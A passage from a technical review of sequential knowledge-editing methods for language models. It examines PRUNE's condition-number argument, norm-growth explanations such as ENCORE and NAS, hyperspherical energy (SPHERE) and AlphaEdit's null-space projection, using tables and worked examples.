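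*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) raises the related objection that PRUNE considers the size of each singular value but not its direction, so it may suppress useful parts of an update and still fail to protect the directions that general ability depends on. The algorithm does not use the preserved keys K0. Ma and colleagues link κ to preserved knowledge through a theorem from matrix perturbation theory, in which the upper bound on the disturbance rises with κ.

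### What the experiments found

Ma and colleagues combined PRUNE with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B, one fact per edit. They used CounterFact on all three models and ZsRE only on LLaMA-2. They didn't test MEND on LLaMA-3 because their editing software, EasyEdit, didn't support it. They measured general ability with four tasks: grade-school mathematics, summarization, open-domain questions and natural language inference. They tested each final model on the whole series of edits, so early facts it had forgotten counted as failures.

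On LLaMA-2 with ZsRE facts, PRUNE had the following effects:

| Editor | General ability without PRUNE | General ability with PRUNE |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Fairly stable up to 50 edits, clear decline beyond 100 | Declines less |
| MEMIT | Fairly stable up to 50 edits, nearly zero by 100 | Close to the unedited model at 100 |
| MEND | Stark decline after 10 edits | Holds up to about 20 edits |

Edit efficacy followed the same pattern. With few edits, PRUNE made almost no difference, as expected of a method that acts only above a threshold. By 100 edits, plain MEMIT scored very low, while MEMIT with PRUNE stayed fairly stable. The MEND result shows that PRUNE can delay the collapse of a poor sequential editor but doesn't make it a good one.

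After 300 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL's general ability was largely unchanged, while that of LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 had fallen to nearly zero. Ma and colleagues infer that larger models are damaged more by the same number of edits. But they compared only three models, and the smallest is also the oldest and has a different design, so size is one of several possible reasons for the difference.

The PRUNE paper also plots κ against general ability for LLaMA-2 edited with CounterFact facts, and steep rises in κ often coincided with rapid declines in performance. An intervention adds to this correlation: when PRUNE was applied to MEMIT, κ stayed much lower and the model kept more of its abilities. But PRUNE lowers κ by making the update smaller, so the benefit could come from either the lower κ or the smaller update. Shrinking the whole summed update by a constant factor would be a useful control, as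 it would for RECT, but the paper doesn't include it. The paper also doesn't compare PRUNE with RECT.

One ablation tests how strongly PRUNE needs to compress large singular values. Ma and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a linear function that halves the excess over σmax. With σmax at 10, this would reduce a singular value of 935 only to 472.5. On GPT-2 XL, the linear version helped, but noticeably less than the logarithm after many edits.

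Ma and colleagues also examined forgotten edits directly. They made 200 ROME edits to LLaMA-2 and took the keys of the first 100 facts. ROME changes a single matrix, so these keys stay the same throughout the series, and any change in their values must come from the matrix. For each key, they compared the value the edit originally wrote with the value the final matrix returned. A plot of the two main directions of variation shows a large gap between the original and final values without PRUNE and a small one with it.

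This is better evidence about interference than a task score, because it measures what happened to the previously edited keys Kp. But it covers only two directions, and a value has thousands of entries. These are probably the directions in which the summed update was largest, where PRUNE acts most strongly, so smaller errors in other directions could remain hidden.

### Applying PRUNE once or repeatedly

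In these main experiments, Ma and colleagues applied PRUNE only once. The editor therefore computed all its updates on a model that was already deteriorating, and the compression came afterwards. They also tried applying PRUNE several times during a series of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, though they don't say how often:

| Score | Once, 100 edits | Repeatedly, 100 edits | Once, 500 edits | Repeatedly, 500 edits |
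|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 99 | 100 | 56.8 | 84.6 |
| Generalization | 92 | 98 | 46.1 | 78.7 |
| Specificity | 74.1 | 76.1 | 72.3 | 75.1 |
| Open-domain questions | 22.6 | 23.0 | 17.9 | 23.0 |
| Summarization | 12.1 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 11.5 |

The two versions perform nearly the same at 100 edits, but repeated application is clearly better at 500. The facts come from CounterFact, so an efficacy of 56.8 is not far above chance. Repeated application may do better because compressing the matrix during the series keeps it from inflating, which interrupts the feedback between matrix size and update size. Later edits can also compensate for what an earlier compression removed, if it overlaps with what they write.

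The longest of these series has only 500 edits, while later comparisons tested PRUNE over thousands. Xu, Ma and colleagues, several of whom also worked on PRUNE, wrote in 2026 that PRUNE and similar methods "only marginally extend the scope of editing".

### Edits to concepts

Ma and colleagues also tested ROME on ConceptEdit, a dataset whose edits change the definition of a concept instead of a single fact. Its extra score, instance change, measures whether the model also changes its view of which things belong to the concept. Each cell gives the percentage for LLaMA-2 without and then with PRUNE:

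| Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Instance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 → 76 | 53 → 58 | 36 → 72 | 25 → 25 |
| 50 | 55 → 57 | 49 → 46 | 20 → 73 | 12 → 8 |
| 100 | 28 → 46 | 30 → 42 | 6 → 64 | 10 → 20 |
| 200 | 10 → 36 | 9 → 35 | 5 → 47 | −9 → 32 |

PRUNE protected unrelated knowledge much better than it protected the edits. After 50 edits, it barely changed efficacy but raised specificity from 20 to 73. After 200 edits, the model with PRUNE gave the new definition in only about a third of cases. The low instance scores suggest that ROME mostly changes the wording of a definition, while the model still assigns the old examples to the concept.

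The general-ability scores from this experiment need more caution. The paper reports that LLaMA-2 with PRUNE solved 91% of the grade-school mathematics problems after 100 edits, which is implausibly high for a 7-billion-parameter model of that generation. GPT-2 XL, a far weaker model, solves about 30% in the repeated-application experiment. The prompt for this task has a slot labelled "HINT" just before the answer, and the paper doesn't explain what goes into it. If the hint contains part of the solution, the task is easier than solving the problem unaided.

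The inference scores also give little sign that the model could still do the task after many edits with PRUNE. The task has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. With PRUNE, the model scored 64% after 20 edits but between 46% and 53% from 50 edits onwards. Without PRUNE, it scored 25% after 20 edits and almost zero after that, probably because it had stopped giving either answer. PRUNE seems to have kept the model responding in the right form.

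There is clearer evidence that PRUNE helps on open-domain questions. After 200 edits, the model answered 22% correctly with PRUNE and none without it. Between 20 and 200 edits, its summarization score fell from 14.3 to 10.6 with PRUNE and from 11.0 to 4.6 without it. The table has no scores for the unedited model, so readers can't tell how much ability the model lost in the first 20 edits.

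## Does a low condition number mean that knowledge is preserved?

A low condition number does not guarantee that knowledge is preserved. Every value a matrix stores can change while its condition number stays low, and the condition number can also become high without any stored value changing. The theorem behind PRUNE concerns how far keys would have to move, but in an edited model the keys stay fixed and the values change.

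### What PRUNE's theorem bounds

Suppose W returns the value v for the key k, and an edit then adds Δ to W. The old key now usually returns something other than v. Ma and colleagues work out how far the key would have to move for the edited matrix to return v again. If k̃ is the moved key, their result comes to

‖k̃ − k‖ / ‖k‖ ≤ (κ/γ)(e₁/σmax) + Ψ((κ/γ)(e₂/σmax)), with γ = 1 − κe₁/σmax

The left side is the distance the key moves, relative to its length. On the right, κ and σmax (the largest singular value) are those of W before the edit. The update is split into two parts. The largest singular value of the part that acts on input directions W uses is e₁, and that of the part that acts on directions W maps to zero is e₂. The function Ψ(x) = x/√(1 + x²) grows with x but stays below 1. The key therefore has to move by at most the relative size of the update, multiplied by κ or somewhat more.

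The theorem has a third term for the parts of a value that W cannot produce. A full-rank matrix with more inputs than outputs can produce every value, so this term is zero. The printed formula for the term contains a different block of the update from the one in the proof, but this error is harmless for the same reason.

The bound holds under these conditions:

- The key is k = W†v, where W† is the pseudoinverse of W. This is the shortest of all the keys for which W returns v, also called the minimum-norm solution. The moved key k̃ is the shortest one for the edited matrix.
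- W has full rank.
- The update is small and "acute", which means that no direction used by one of the two matrices is at right angles to every direction used by the other.
- γ is positive, so e₁ is smaller than σmin, the smallest singular value of W.

Ma and colleagues checked some single updates and found that their largest singular values were much smaller than W's. The last condition is stricter, and if κ is 100, it requires e₁ to stay below 1% of σmax. PRUNE does not enforce this, because it leaves every singular value of the summed update up to σmax unchanged.

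Because κ is σmax divided by σmin, σmax cancels out of the bound. The first term becomes e₁/(σmin − e₁), and the second becomes Ψ(e₂/(σmin − e₁)). If σmin is 5, e₁ is 1 and e₂ is 0, the bound is 25% whether σmax is 10 (κ = 2) or 1,000 (κ = 200).

This weakens the argument that Ma and colleagues base on the theorem. They argue that κ is much higher after 200 edits, so the 201st edit is likely to disturb the old pairs much more than the first one did. But in their measurements the smallest singular value hardly moved, and κ rose because σmax rose. This rise leaves the bound unchanged unless the updates grow too. Later updates probably did grow, as the MEMIT figures suggest, so the conclusion may still be right, but the cause would be the size of the updates.

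### Why the bound misses the damage

When a model with one edited matrix processes an old prompt, the key k reaches that matrix unchanged, so the value shifts by Δk. The length of that shift is at most the largest singular value of Δ times the length of k. This bound doesn't involve the condition number κ.

Averaged over many keys, the change in a value also depends on the update and on where the keys lie, but not on the singular values of W. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the expected squared change equals the sum of the diagonal entries of ΔCΔᵀ, where C is the average of kkᵀ over the model's keys. They also collected about 40 million keys from layer 8 of LLaMA-3 8B and of GPT-J, using Wikipedia text. In both models, the top 1% of the key matrix's singular values made up over 23% of the sum of all its singular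 values, so some directions matter far more than others.

The assumption that k is the shortest possible key is also doubtful. In LLaMA-3 8B, a key has 14,336 entries and a value has 4,096, so even a full-rank W maps 10,240 independent input directions to zero. Adding any combination of those directions to a key leaves its value unchanged, and the shortest key for a given value has no component along them. Real keys come from the layer's first matrix and a nonlinear function, and nothing in that step removes those components. Ma and colleagues note that W has more inputs than outputs, but use this only to argue that a suitable moved key exists.

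The part of a key that W ignores matters because an edit can make the output depend on it. Suppose W has the single row (2, 0). The keys (1, 0) and (1, 5) both return 2, and (1, 0) is the shortest key that does. After an edit adds (0, 1) to W, the first key still returns 2, but the second returns 7. The theorem's moved key is (0.8, 0.4), which is 0.45 away from (1, 0). The bound is also 0.45, so it is as tight as possible here, but it doesn't measure the change in either key's output, which is 0 for the first key and 5 for the second.

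Even when all the conditions hold, an upper bound doesn't measure damage, because it can rise from 10% to 1,000% while the actual movement stays at 5%.

### Two counterexamples

The two-by-two identity matrix returns every key unchanged. If we edit it ninety times, rotating the outputs by 1 degree each time, both singular values stay at 1, and so does κ, because rotations don't stretch anything. After all ninety edits, the matrix returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0), and every other value is also at right angles to its original. The theorem allows this because it bounds each edit separately, and ninety small changes add up. PRUNE would leave the first sixty rotations unchanged, since the singular values of the summed update don't exceed σmax until the total rotation passes 60 degrees.

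Conversely, suppose every preserved key lies along the first axis, and an edit multiplies the second axis by 100. This raises κ to 100, but no stored value changes because no preserved key has a component along the second axis. PRUNE with a natural logarithm would reduce the update's singular value from 99 to 5.6. This would protect no stored values, and it would remove most of any new fact the edit had written along the second axis.

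The table also includes a third change, which multiplies the whole matrix by 100. The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the identity matrix has a norm of 1.4.

| Change to the identity matrix | κ afterwards | Norm afterwards | Effect on preserved values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety 1-degree rotations | 1 | 1.4 | All turn by 90 degrees |
| Multiplying the unused axis by 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
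| Multiplying everything by 100 | 1 | 141 | All become 100 times longer |

The norm does no better than κ in the first two rows.

Xu and colleagues prove that multiplying W on the left by an orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, changes neither κ nor the norm. They also applied a series of random orthogonal matrices to an edited layer of LLaMA-3 8B, and both stayed flat. They present this as evidence of numerical stability, but they plot only κ and the norm. A rotation drawn uniformly at random in thousands of dimensions turns a typical value vector almost at right angles to its old direction, so one such rotation would probably ruin the layer.

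Their editing method, MOSE (Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing), doesn't choose its rotation at random. It looks for the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes

μ‖RWK0 − WK0‖² + ‖RWK1 − V1‖²

The first term keeps the preserved values in place, which a constant κ alone would not do. Xu and colleagues report that MOSE improves editing performance by 12.08% over existing methods and retains 95.73% of general ability. Since MOSE holds both κ and the norm fixed and also penalizes changes to preserved values, we can't tell from these results which of the three helps. Because a rotation can't lengthen a value, MOSE also can't exactly reach a target that is longer than the current value.

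### Does κ cause the loss or follow the growth of the update?

The stronger evidence for PRUNE comes from its experiments, in which κ and the loss of general ability rose together and compression preserved some of that ability. But PRUNE lowers κ by shrinking the update, so the experiments don't show whether the benefit comes from the lower κ or the smaller update. The algebra above makes size the more likely cause, since the theorem gives no reason why a larger σmax alone should do harm.

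For editors whose updates keep growing, a steep rise in κ can still be a sign that the model is about to fail. κ is less useful as a target, because an editor can hold it constant while changing every stored value.

### Growth of the weight norm

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) propose how growth in the edited matrices could damage a model. (This paper, also titled *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, is the one that measured the tenfold norm growth under MEMIT.) Every layer adds its output to the hidden state, so as the edited matrices grow, the outputs of their layers come to dominate it. This helps the edits succeed because the edited layers can override the others, which Gupta and colleagues call "importance hacking". It also drowns out information from the other layers that other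 tasks may need.

They tested this by making 10,000 CounterFact edits to layers 4 to 8 of LLaMA-3 8B, in batches of 100, and then running the model on 30,000 Wikipedia examples. They measured the length (norm) of the output vector from each part of the network as a share of the total. Layer 8's feed-forward output accounted for about 1% before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. After MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. These shares are more informative than a rising norm alone because they link the growth to a change in what later layers receive.

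Their method, ENCORE, makes two changes to MEMIT. One is a penalty on the squared norm of the update, which adds λI to the matrix that MEMIT inverts:

Δ = RK1ᵀ(μK0K0ᵀ + K1K1ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The ridge strength λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the penalty applies to each batch's update, it slows the growth but does not limit the total.

The other change is to stop the search for the target value earlier. MEMIT and similar editors keep optimizing after the new object has become the most probable answer. Facts that unedited models could recall had an average probability of 0.39 to 0.52, while edited facts reached between 0.65 and 0.99, depending on the model and editor. ENCORE stops as soon as the new object is the most probable answer in every context used for the search. Stopping early also makes editing LLaMA-3 about 60% faster than with MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

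These are the CounterFact results after 10,000 edits. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three CounterFact scores:

| Method | LLaMA-2 7B, overall | LLaMA-2 7B, fluency | LLaMA-3 8B, overall | LLaMA-3 8B, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 67.9 | 443 | 50.1 | 373 |
| With early stopping | 73.9 | 542 | 57.2 | 561 |
| With the norm penalty | 74.9 | 540 | 71.9 | 367 |
| With both (ENCORE) | 76.0 | 560 | 73.7 | 524 |

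On LLaMA-3, the norm penalty raised the overall score from chance level to 71.9 but did not improve fluency. Early stopping improved fluency a lot but the overall score only a little. Norm growth therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for that model. The results for general ability, averaged over six tasks including MMLU, also suggest two causes. On LLaMA-2 the norm penalty accounted for most of the benefit, while LLaMA-3 needed both the penalty and early stopping. Gupta and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability after 10,000 edits when both were used.

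The penalty helped much less when added to AlphaEdit or to EMMET, a version of ROME that edits in batches. AlphaEdit already penalizes the size of its updates, which may be part of the reason.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* controls the norm at a different point, the target values. Its method, NAS, fixes the length of each target value based on the original model, which breaks the feedback between longer values and a larger matrix. The paper reports that this substantially increases the number of edits a model can withstand, with almost no added computation. This result is further evidence that norm growth matters, and NAS achieves it without using κ.

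### Hyperspherical energy

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, look at the angles between the rows of W. They scale every row to length 1, so that each becomes a point on a sphere, and calculate the hyperspherical energy:

HE = Σ 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖ˢ

The sum runs over all pairs of scaled rows ŵᵢ and ŵⱼ, and s is a positive number. The energy rises as the rows' directions cluster together.

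They made 5,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3 8B in batches of 100 with each of six editors: fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit. Falls in editing performance coincided with sharp changes in energy. Most of the editors collapsed well before 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit lasted longest and kept the energy steadiest. As with κ, this is a correlation between two measures that both worsen as edits accumulate.

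Liu and colleagues also prove that a large change in energy implies a large change in outputs, assuming that the keys are the standard basis vectors, each with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. This gives a lower bound on damage, which PRUNE's theorem doesn't. Under that assumption, the total squared change in the values is the sum of the update's squared entries. The proof therefore shows that an update that greatly changes the energy must be large, but not that the update acts on real keys, which are concentrated in a few directions.

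The theorem also doesn't match the experiment, because the proof measures distances between rows at their original lengths, while the experiment scales the rows first. Doubling every weight would change the distances in the proof but not those in the experiment. And the bound is zero when the energy stays constant, as it does in the rotation example, where the two rows remain at right angles.

The SPHERE method finds the input directions that W amplifies most, collects them as the columns of a matrix U, and multiplies the update by I − αUUᵀ. It doesn't calculate the energy while editing. With α at 1, the projection removes the update's entire effect along those directions, and a smaller α only weakens that effect. The projection changes the update's direction and also its size, which it can only reduce.

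SPHERE can follow any editor that produces an update. Liu and colleagues' main results add it to AlphaEdit, for 15,000 edits on LLaMA-3 8B and 5,000 on Qwen2.5 7B. They score both datasets by the stricter top-answer rule. Each cell gives AlphaEdit's score without and then with SPHERE:

| Model and dataset | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Specificity before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
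| LLaMA-3, ZsRE | 86.6 → 90.0 | 81.3 → 84.7 | 28.8 → 45.4 | 38.0 |
| LLaMA-3, CounterFact | 4.4 → 52.9 | 1.7 → 32.1 | 0.6 → 5.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5, ZsRE | 42.0 → 70.0 | 40.0 → 65.4 | 13.9 → 27.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 43.9 → 60.8 | 24.4 → 29.2 | 2.3 → 3.8 | 15.1 |

The gains are large where AlphaEdit alone had failed, but on CounterFact both models still lost most of their correct answers about neighbouring subjects. Liu and colleagues also report that LLaMA-3 with SPHERE kept its original performance on four general tasks after 15,000 edits, while its scores with the other methods fell towards zero. The projection took 3% to 7% of the total editing time. These results don't show that energy caused the gains, because a smaller update, or one that avoids W's strongest directions, could have helped for other reasons.

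### Tests that hold the size fixed

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* tests how the effect of a fixed-size change depends on its direction, using feed-forward matrices of LLaMA-3 8B. W's singular directions were sorted from strongest to weakest into ten groups, each holding a tenth of the sum of the singular values. A random change was then added to one group's input directions at a time. Although every change had the same norm, changes to the strongest groups sharply reduced general ability, while changes to the weakest three had little or no effect.

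The result also gives a reason to doubt κ as a measure of preserved knowledge. κ depends on the smallest singular value, which belongs to the weakest group, so a change in that group can alter κ considerably while hardly affecting the model.

The paper also followed W's strongest directions over 2,000 MEMIT edits, made in 20 batches of 100. These directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to the originals. κ doesn't measure this rotation, but the rotation may be another effect of the update's size, because an update that grows larger than W replaces W's strongest directions with its own. The timing also doesn't match exactly, since editing performance and general ability fell rapidly after the tenth batch, while the paper's measure of overall similarity dropped sharply only after about the fifteenth.

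Two other papers conclude that an update's size and direction both matter. *O-Edit* (2024) calls a smaller summed update "necessary but not sufficient" for improving sequential editing. It attributes its own success to choosing directions in which edits interfere little with one another. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines a normalization step shared by several editors that stay stable over long series of edits. It finds that their updates keep a bounded norm and become nearly orthogonal to one another. It credits the bounded norm with preventing collapse and the near-orthogonality with preventing the model from forgetting earlier edits.

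None of these experiments varies κ at a fixed norm and then tests the model, although such a test would be simple. Halving only the smallest singular value of W would double κ and barely change the norm, while rotating W's outputs would change neither. If κ caused the damage, halving the singular value should hurt the model and the rotation should not. The perturbation results suggest the opposite, because changes to the weakest directions did the least harm, while a large rotation changes every value the matrix returns.

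## How does AlphaEdit keep updates away from preserved knowledge?

AlphaEdit removes the part of each update that acts on preserved keys and keeps the rest. Fang and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The method chooses layers, keys and target values as MEMIT does, and changes only the least-squares problem used to compute the update from them.

### Why a projected update leaves preserved values alone

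An update Δ leaves the preserved values unchanged if ΔK0 = 0, because then (W + Δ)K0 = WK0 = V0. An update computed without this condition will almost never meet it. AlphaEdit enforces the condition with a projector P, a square matrix for which PK0 = 0. Whatever Δ is, adding ΔP to the weights gives

(W + ΔP)K0 = WK0 + Δ(PK0) = WK0

For a single key k, the update adds Δ(Pk) to the value. P removes the part of k that lies in the span of the preserved keys, and Δ acts on the rest. If k is a preserved key, Pk is zero, so its value stays the same however large Δ is.

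P limits which keys the update responds to, but not what the update can add to a value. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that if a fact is edited in one language and queried in another that needs a shift in a different direction, projecting the keys cannot supply that shift.

### Building the projector

For LLaMA-3 8B, K0 is a 14,336 × 100,000 matrix. AlphaEdit instead works with K0K0ᵀ, a 14,336 × 14,336 matrix with about a seventh as many entries. K0K0ᵀ can be computed by adding the contribution of one key at a time, so K0 never has to be stored.

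This shortcut is safe because K0 and K0K0ᵀ have the same null space. If a row vector δ satisfies δK0 = 0, then δK0K0ᵀ = 0 as well. Conversely, if δK0K0ᵀ = 0, then multiplying on the right by δᵀ gives δK0K0ᵀδᵀ = ‖δK0‖² = 0, so δK0 = 0.

The projector then takes three steps for each edited layer:

1. Decompose K0K0ᵀ into its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Fang and colleagues use a singular value decomposition, which gives the same result for this kind of matrix.
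2. Discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above a threshold τ. These are the directions that preserved keys use.
3. Put the remaining eigenvectors in the columns of a matrix Û and set P = ÛÛᵀ.

If τ were zero, PK0 would be exactly zero. But real keys usually have at least a small component in every direction, so Fang and colleagues set τ to 0.01 instead. This makes the null space approximate, so preserved values can change slightly. Their total squared change is at most τ times the sum of the update's squared entries, so a larger update can change them more.

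An editor can compute P once and reuse it for the whole series of edits. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) timed both steps for LLaMA-3 8B on a single graphics card. Collecting the statistics from 100,000 Wikipedia samples and decomposing the matrices took 10.8 hours, while each batch of 100 edits then took a little over three minutes.

### The origin in continual learning

Fang and colleagues modeled the projection on Adam-NSCL, a 2021 training method for continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. According to *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021), Adam-NSCL collects the covariance of each layer's inputs on earlier tasks, builds the projection matrix P from the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues, and multiplies every gradient step by P. The weights then move only in directions orthogonal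 to the earlier inputs.

Adam-NSCL also approximates the null space. It keeps the directions whose singular values are at most a fixed multiple of the smallest one, according to *LibContinual* (2025), a software library and survey of continual learning. This cutoff adjusts to the scale of the data, whereas AlphaEdit's τ is an absolute number. Restricting the update space also limits how well the network can learn new tasks, according to the survey.

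Image classification results give some idea of how much protection the approximate version offers. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) compares Adam-NSCL with EWC, which uses a penalty to discourage changes to important weights but forbids none. The change on earlier tasks is the average gain or loss in accuracy, in percentage points, by the end of training:

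| Benchmark | Adam-NSCL, accuracy | EWC, accuracy | Adam-NSCL, change on earlier tasks | EWC, change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 in 10 tasks | 75.0 | 70.8 | −3.0 | −2.8 |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks | 75.6 | 71.7 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| TinyImageNet in 25 tasks | 59.1 | 52.3 | −7.2 | −6.7 |

Adam-NSCL was more accurate overall, but it forgot roughly as much as EWC did. The projection did not eliminate forgetting even in the setting it was designed for.

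AlphaEdit solves for each update in one step, whereas Adam-NSCL projects thousands of gradient steps. Adam-NSCL also adds every finished task to the covariance and rebuilds the projection matrix P, while AlphaEdit keeps P fixed. Facts from earlier edits therefore never enter AlphaEdit's projection, and a separate penalty has to protect them.

### The closed form

With ΔP in place of Δ, MEMIT's penalty ‖ΔK0‖² is zero by construction, so AlphaEdit drops it and minimizes

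‖(W + ΔP)K1 − V1‖² + ‖ΔPKp‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

The first term writes the new facts. The second penalizes changes to the values of previously edited keys Kp. The third is a ridge term of strength λ, like the one in ENCORE.

The ridge term is needed because there are far fewer edited keys than directions. A batch of 100 facts determines the update along at most 100 directions. Without the ridge term, the update along the remaining directions would be undetermined, and the matrix in the solution would have no inverse.

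To solve the problem, set the derivative to zero, with R again standing for the residual:

(ΔPK1 − R)K1ᵀP + ΔPKpKpᵀP + λΔP = 0

Collecting the terms that contain ΔP gives the update that AlphaEdit adds to W. For comparison, Fang and colleagues also write out MEMIT's solution with a term for Kp:

| Method | Update added to W |
|---|---|
| MEMIT, with a term for Kp | RK1ᵀ(K0K0ᵀ + KpKpᵀ + K1K1ᵀ)⁻¹ |
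| AlphaEdit | RK1ᵀP(KpKpᵀP + K1K1ᵀP + λI)⁻¹ |

AlphaEdit replaces the term K0K0ᵀ in the inverse with P and λI. Its formula can be rewritten in an equivalent form that ends in P, so the update maps every preserved key to zero if the null space is exact.

MEMIT's objective explicitly penalizes changes to preserved values, so *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) is too harsh on MEMIT when it describes preservation under ROME and MEMIT as only a by-product of the optimization. AlphaEdit replaces this graded penalty with a binary rule that either allows or blocks each direction of change.

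The difference is easiest to see by listing the price of a change in each direction. Suppose the eigenvalues come from the average of kkᵀ over the preserved keys, as in MEMIT, and that the covariance weight μ is 15,000. The cells show the penalty per unit of squared change, with λ = 1 for AlphaEdit:

| Eigenvalue of the direction | MEMIT | AlphaEdit, τ = 0.01 | AlphaEdit, τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
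| 1 | 15,000 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 0.015 | 225 | Forbidden | 1 |
| 0.005 | 75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

AlphaEdit restricts updates more than MEMIT does in directions above the threshold, but much less in weakly used directions just below it, where it fits new facts. MEMIT can already update completely empty directions without penalty.

### A worked example

In a small example, keys have three entries and the preserved keys span the first two axes. Their null space is the third axis, so P keeps only a key's third entry. W has a single row, and we want to raise the value of the key k = (0.8, 0, 0.6) by 1. This key has length 1, and Pk = (0, 0, 0.6).

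Without protection, the smallest update that writes the fact exactly is (0.8, 0, 0.6), which also has length 1. It shifts the value of the preserved key (1, 0, 0) by 0.8.

With the projection, only the third entry of the update can be nonzero. It has to be 1/0.6, or about 1.67, to raise the value by 1. The preserved values don't change, but the update is 1.67 times as long as the unprojected one. The value of any other key with a large third entry now changes more. For example, the value of (0, 0, 1) rises by 1.67 instead of 0.6.

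On this matrix, MEMIT's objective also gives (0, 0, 1.67), because that update writes the fact without changing any preserved value. Projection makes a difference here only if the third axis is nearly but not completely empty, or if a ridge term is added.

The ridge term stops the update short of its target. If d is the third entry, AlphaEdit minimizes (0.6d − 1)² + λd², which gives

d = 0.6 / (0.36 + λ)

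The value rises by 0.6d, so the update writes 0.36/(0.36 + λ) of the residual, or about 26% at λ = 1. The ridge term alone would have reduced this share to 50%, and projecting the key reduces it further to 26%.

It also matters whether the projection is applied while solving for the update or afterwards. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* writes AlphaEdit as MEMIT's update multiplied by P. Such an update is safe for the preserved keys, but it is computed as if every direction were available. If we project the unprotected update (0.8, 0, 0.6) afterwards, (0, 0, 0.6) remains, which raises the value by only 0.36. AlphaEdit includes P in the objective, so the solution can enlarge the third entry to make up for the missing first one. Projecting afterwards is still attractive for other editors because it takes one extra line of code, as Fang and colleagues emphasize.

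### Edits whose keys resemble preserved ones

For a single new fact with no earlier edits, the share of the residual that AlphaEdit writes is

‖Pk‖² / (‖Pk‖² + λ)

The more a key resembles the preserved ones, the shorter Pk becomes and the harder the fact is to write. These are the figures for several keys of length 1 in the example:

| Edit key | Length of Pk | Length of the update for an exact fit | Share written at λ = 1 |
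|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1.67 | 26% |
| (0.98, 0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 5 | 4% |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | Impossible | 0% |

In the last row, preserving and editing conflict directly. If the edit key lies entirely within the span of the preserved keys, the projection removes all of it and the edit does nothing. This could easily happen in principle, because K0 comes from Wikipedia text, and Wikipedia often mentions the subjects of facts worth correcting.

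The threshold makes such edits possible. In an average over 100,000 keys, one key adds at most its squared length divided by 100,000 to an eigenvalue, so a subject that appears once is unlikely to raise a direction's eigenvalue above 0.01. AlphaEdit therefore protects directions that many keys share, and it fully protects a single key only if the key lies within them. Yang and colleagues found that only a few dozen directions of LLaMA-3 8B exceeded the default threshold, but the projection can still remove much of a real key's length if the key points mostly along those directions.

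The toy example exaggerates how much of an edit gets lost. AlphaEdit's efficacy on CounterFact is usually above 98%, which would be surprising if the model received only a quarter of each change. One reason is that the share it receives depends on ‖Pk‖² relative to λ, and real keys need not have length 1. With a projected key of length 3 and the same ridge strength of 1, the model would receive 90% of the change.

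Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit spreads each edit over several layers. If each of five layers writes 26% of its assigned share and these changes simply add up, together they write about 49% of the full change. CounterFact's efficacy score is also lenient and can count a partial change as a success.

Another cost of the projection is that it makes some different keys look the same. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026), a study of whether an attacker can recover edited subjects from the weights, writes a single AlphaEdit batch in this equivalent form for λ = 1:

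R(I + K1ᵀPK1)⁻¹K1ᵀP

The keys enter this formula only through PK1, so two keys that differ only along preserved directions, such as (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), produce the same update for the same residual. Any projected update also changes both keys' values by the same amount, so an edit meant for one has its full effect on the other. An unprojected update could raise one key's value without changing the other's.

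### Hard protection for K0, soft protection for Kp

AlphaEdit protects the preserved keys with a hard constraint. It excludes any update that acts on directions above the threshold, however much that update would help fit a new fact. Previously edited keys get only soft protection, because changing their values adds a penalty to the objective that AlphaEdit minimizes.

The two similar keys show how this works. Suppose an earlier edit wrote a fact with the key (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the next edit should raise the value of (0, 0.8, 0.6) by 1. AlphaEdit now minimizes

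(0.6d − 1)² + (0.6d)² + λd²

If λ is close to zero, the best compromise raises both values by 0.5. The new fact gets half of its intended change, and the old fact's value shifts by the same amount. With λ = 1, both values rise by 0.21. In either case, the values for the preserved keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) do not change.

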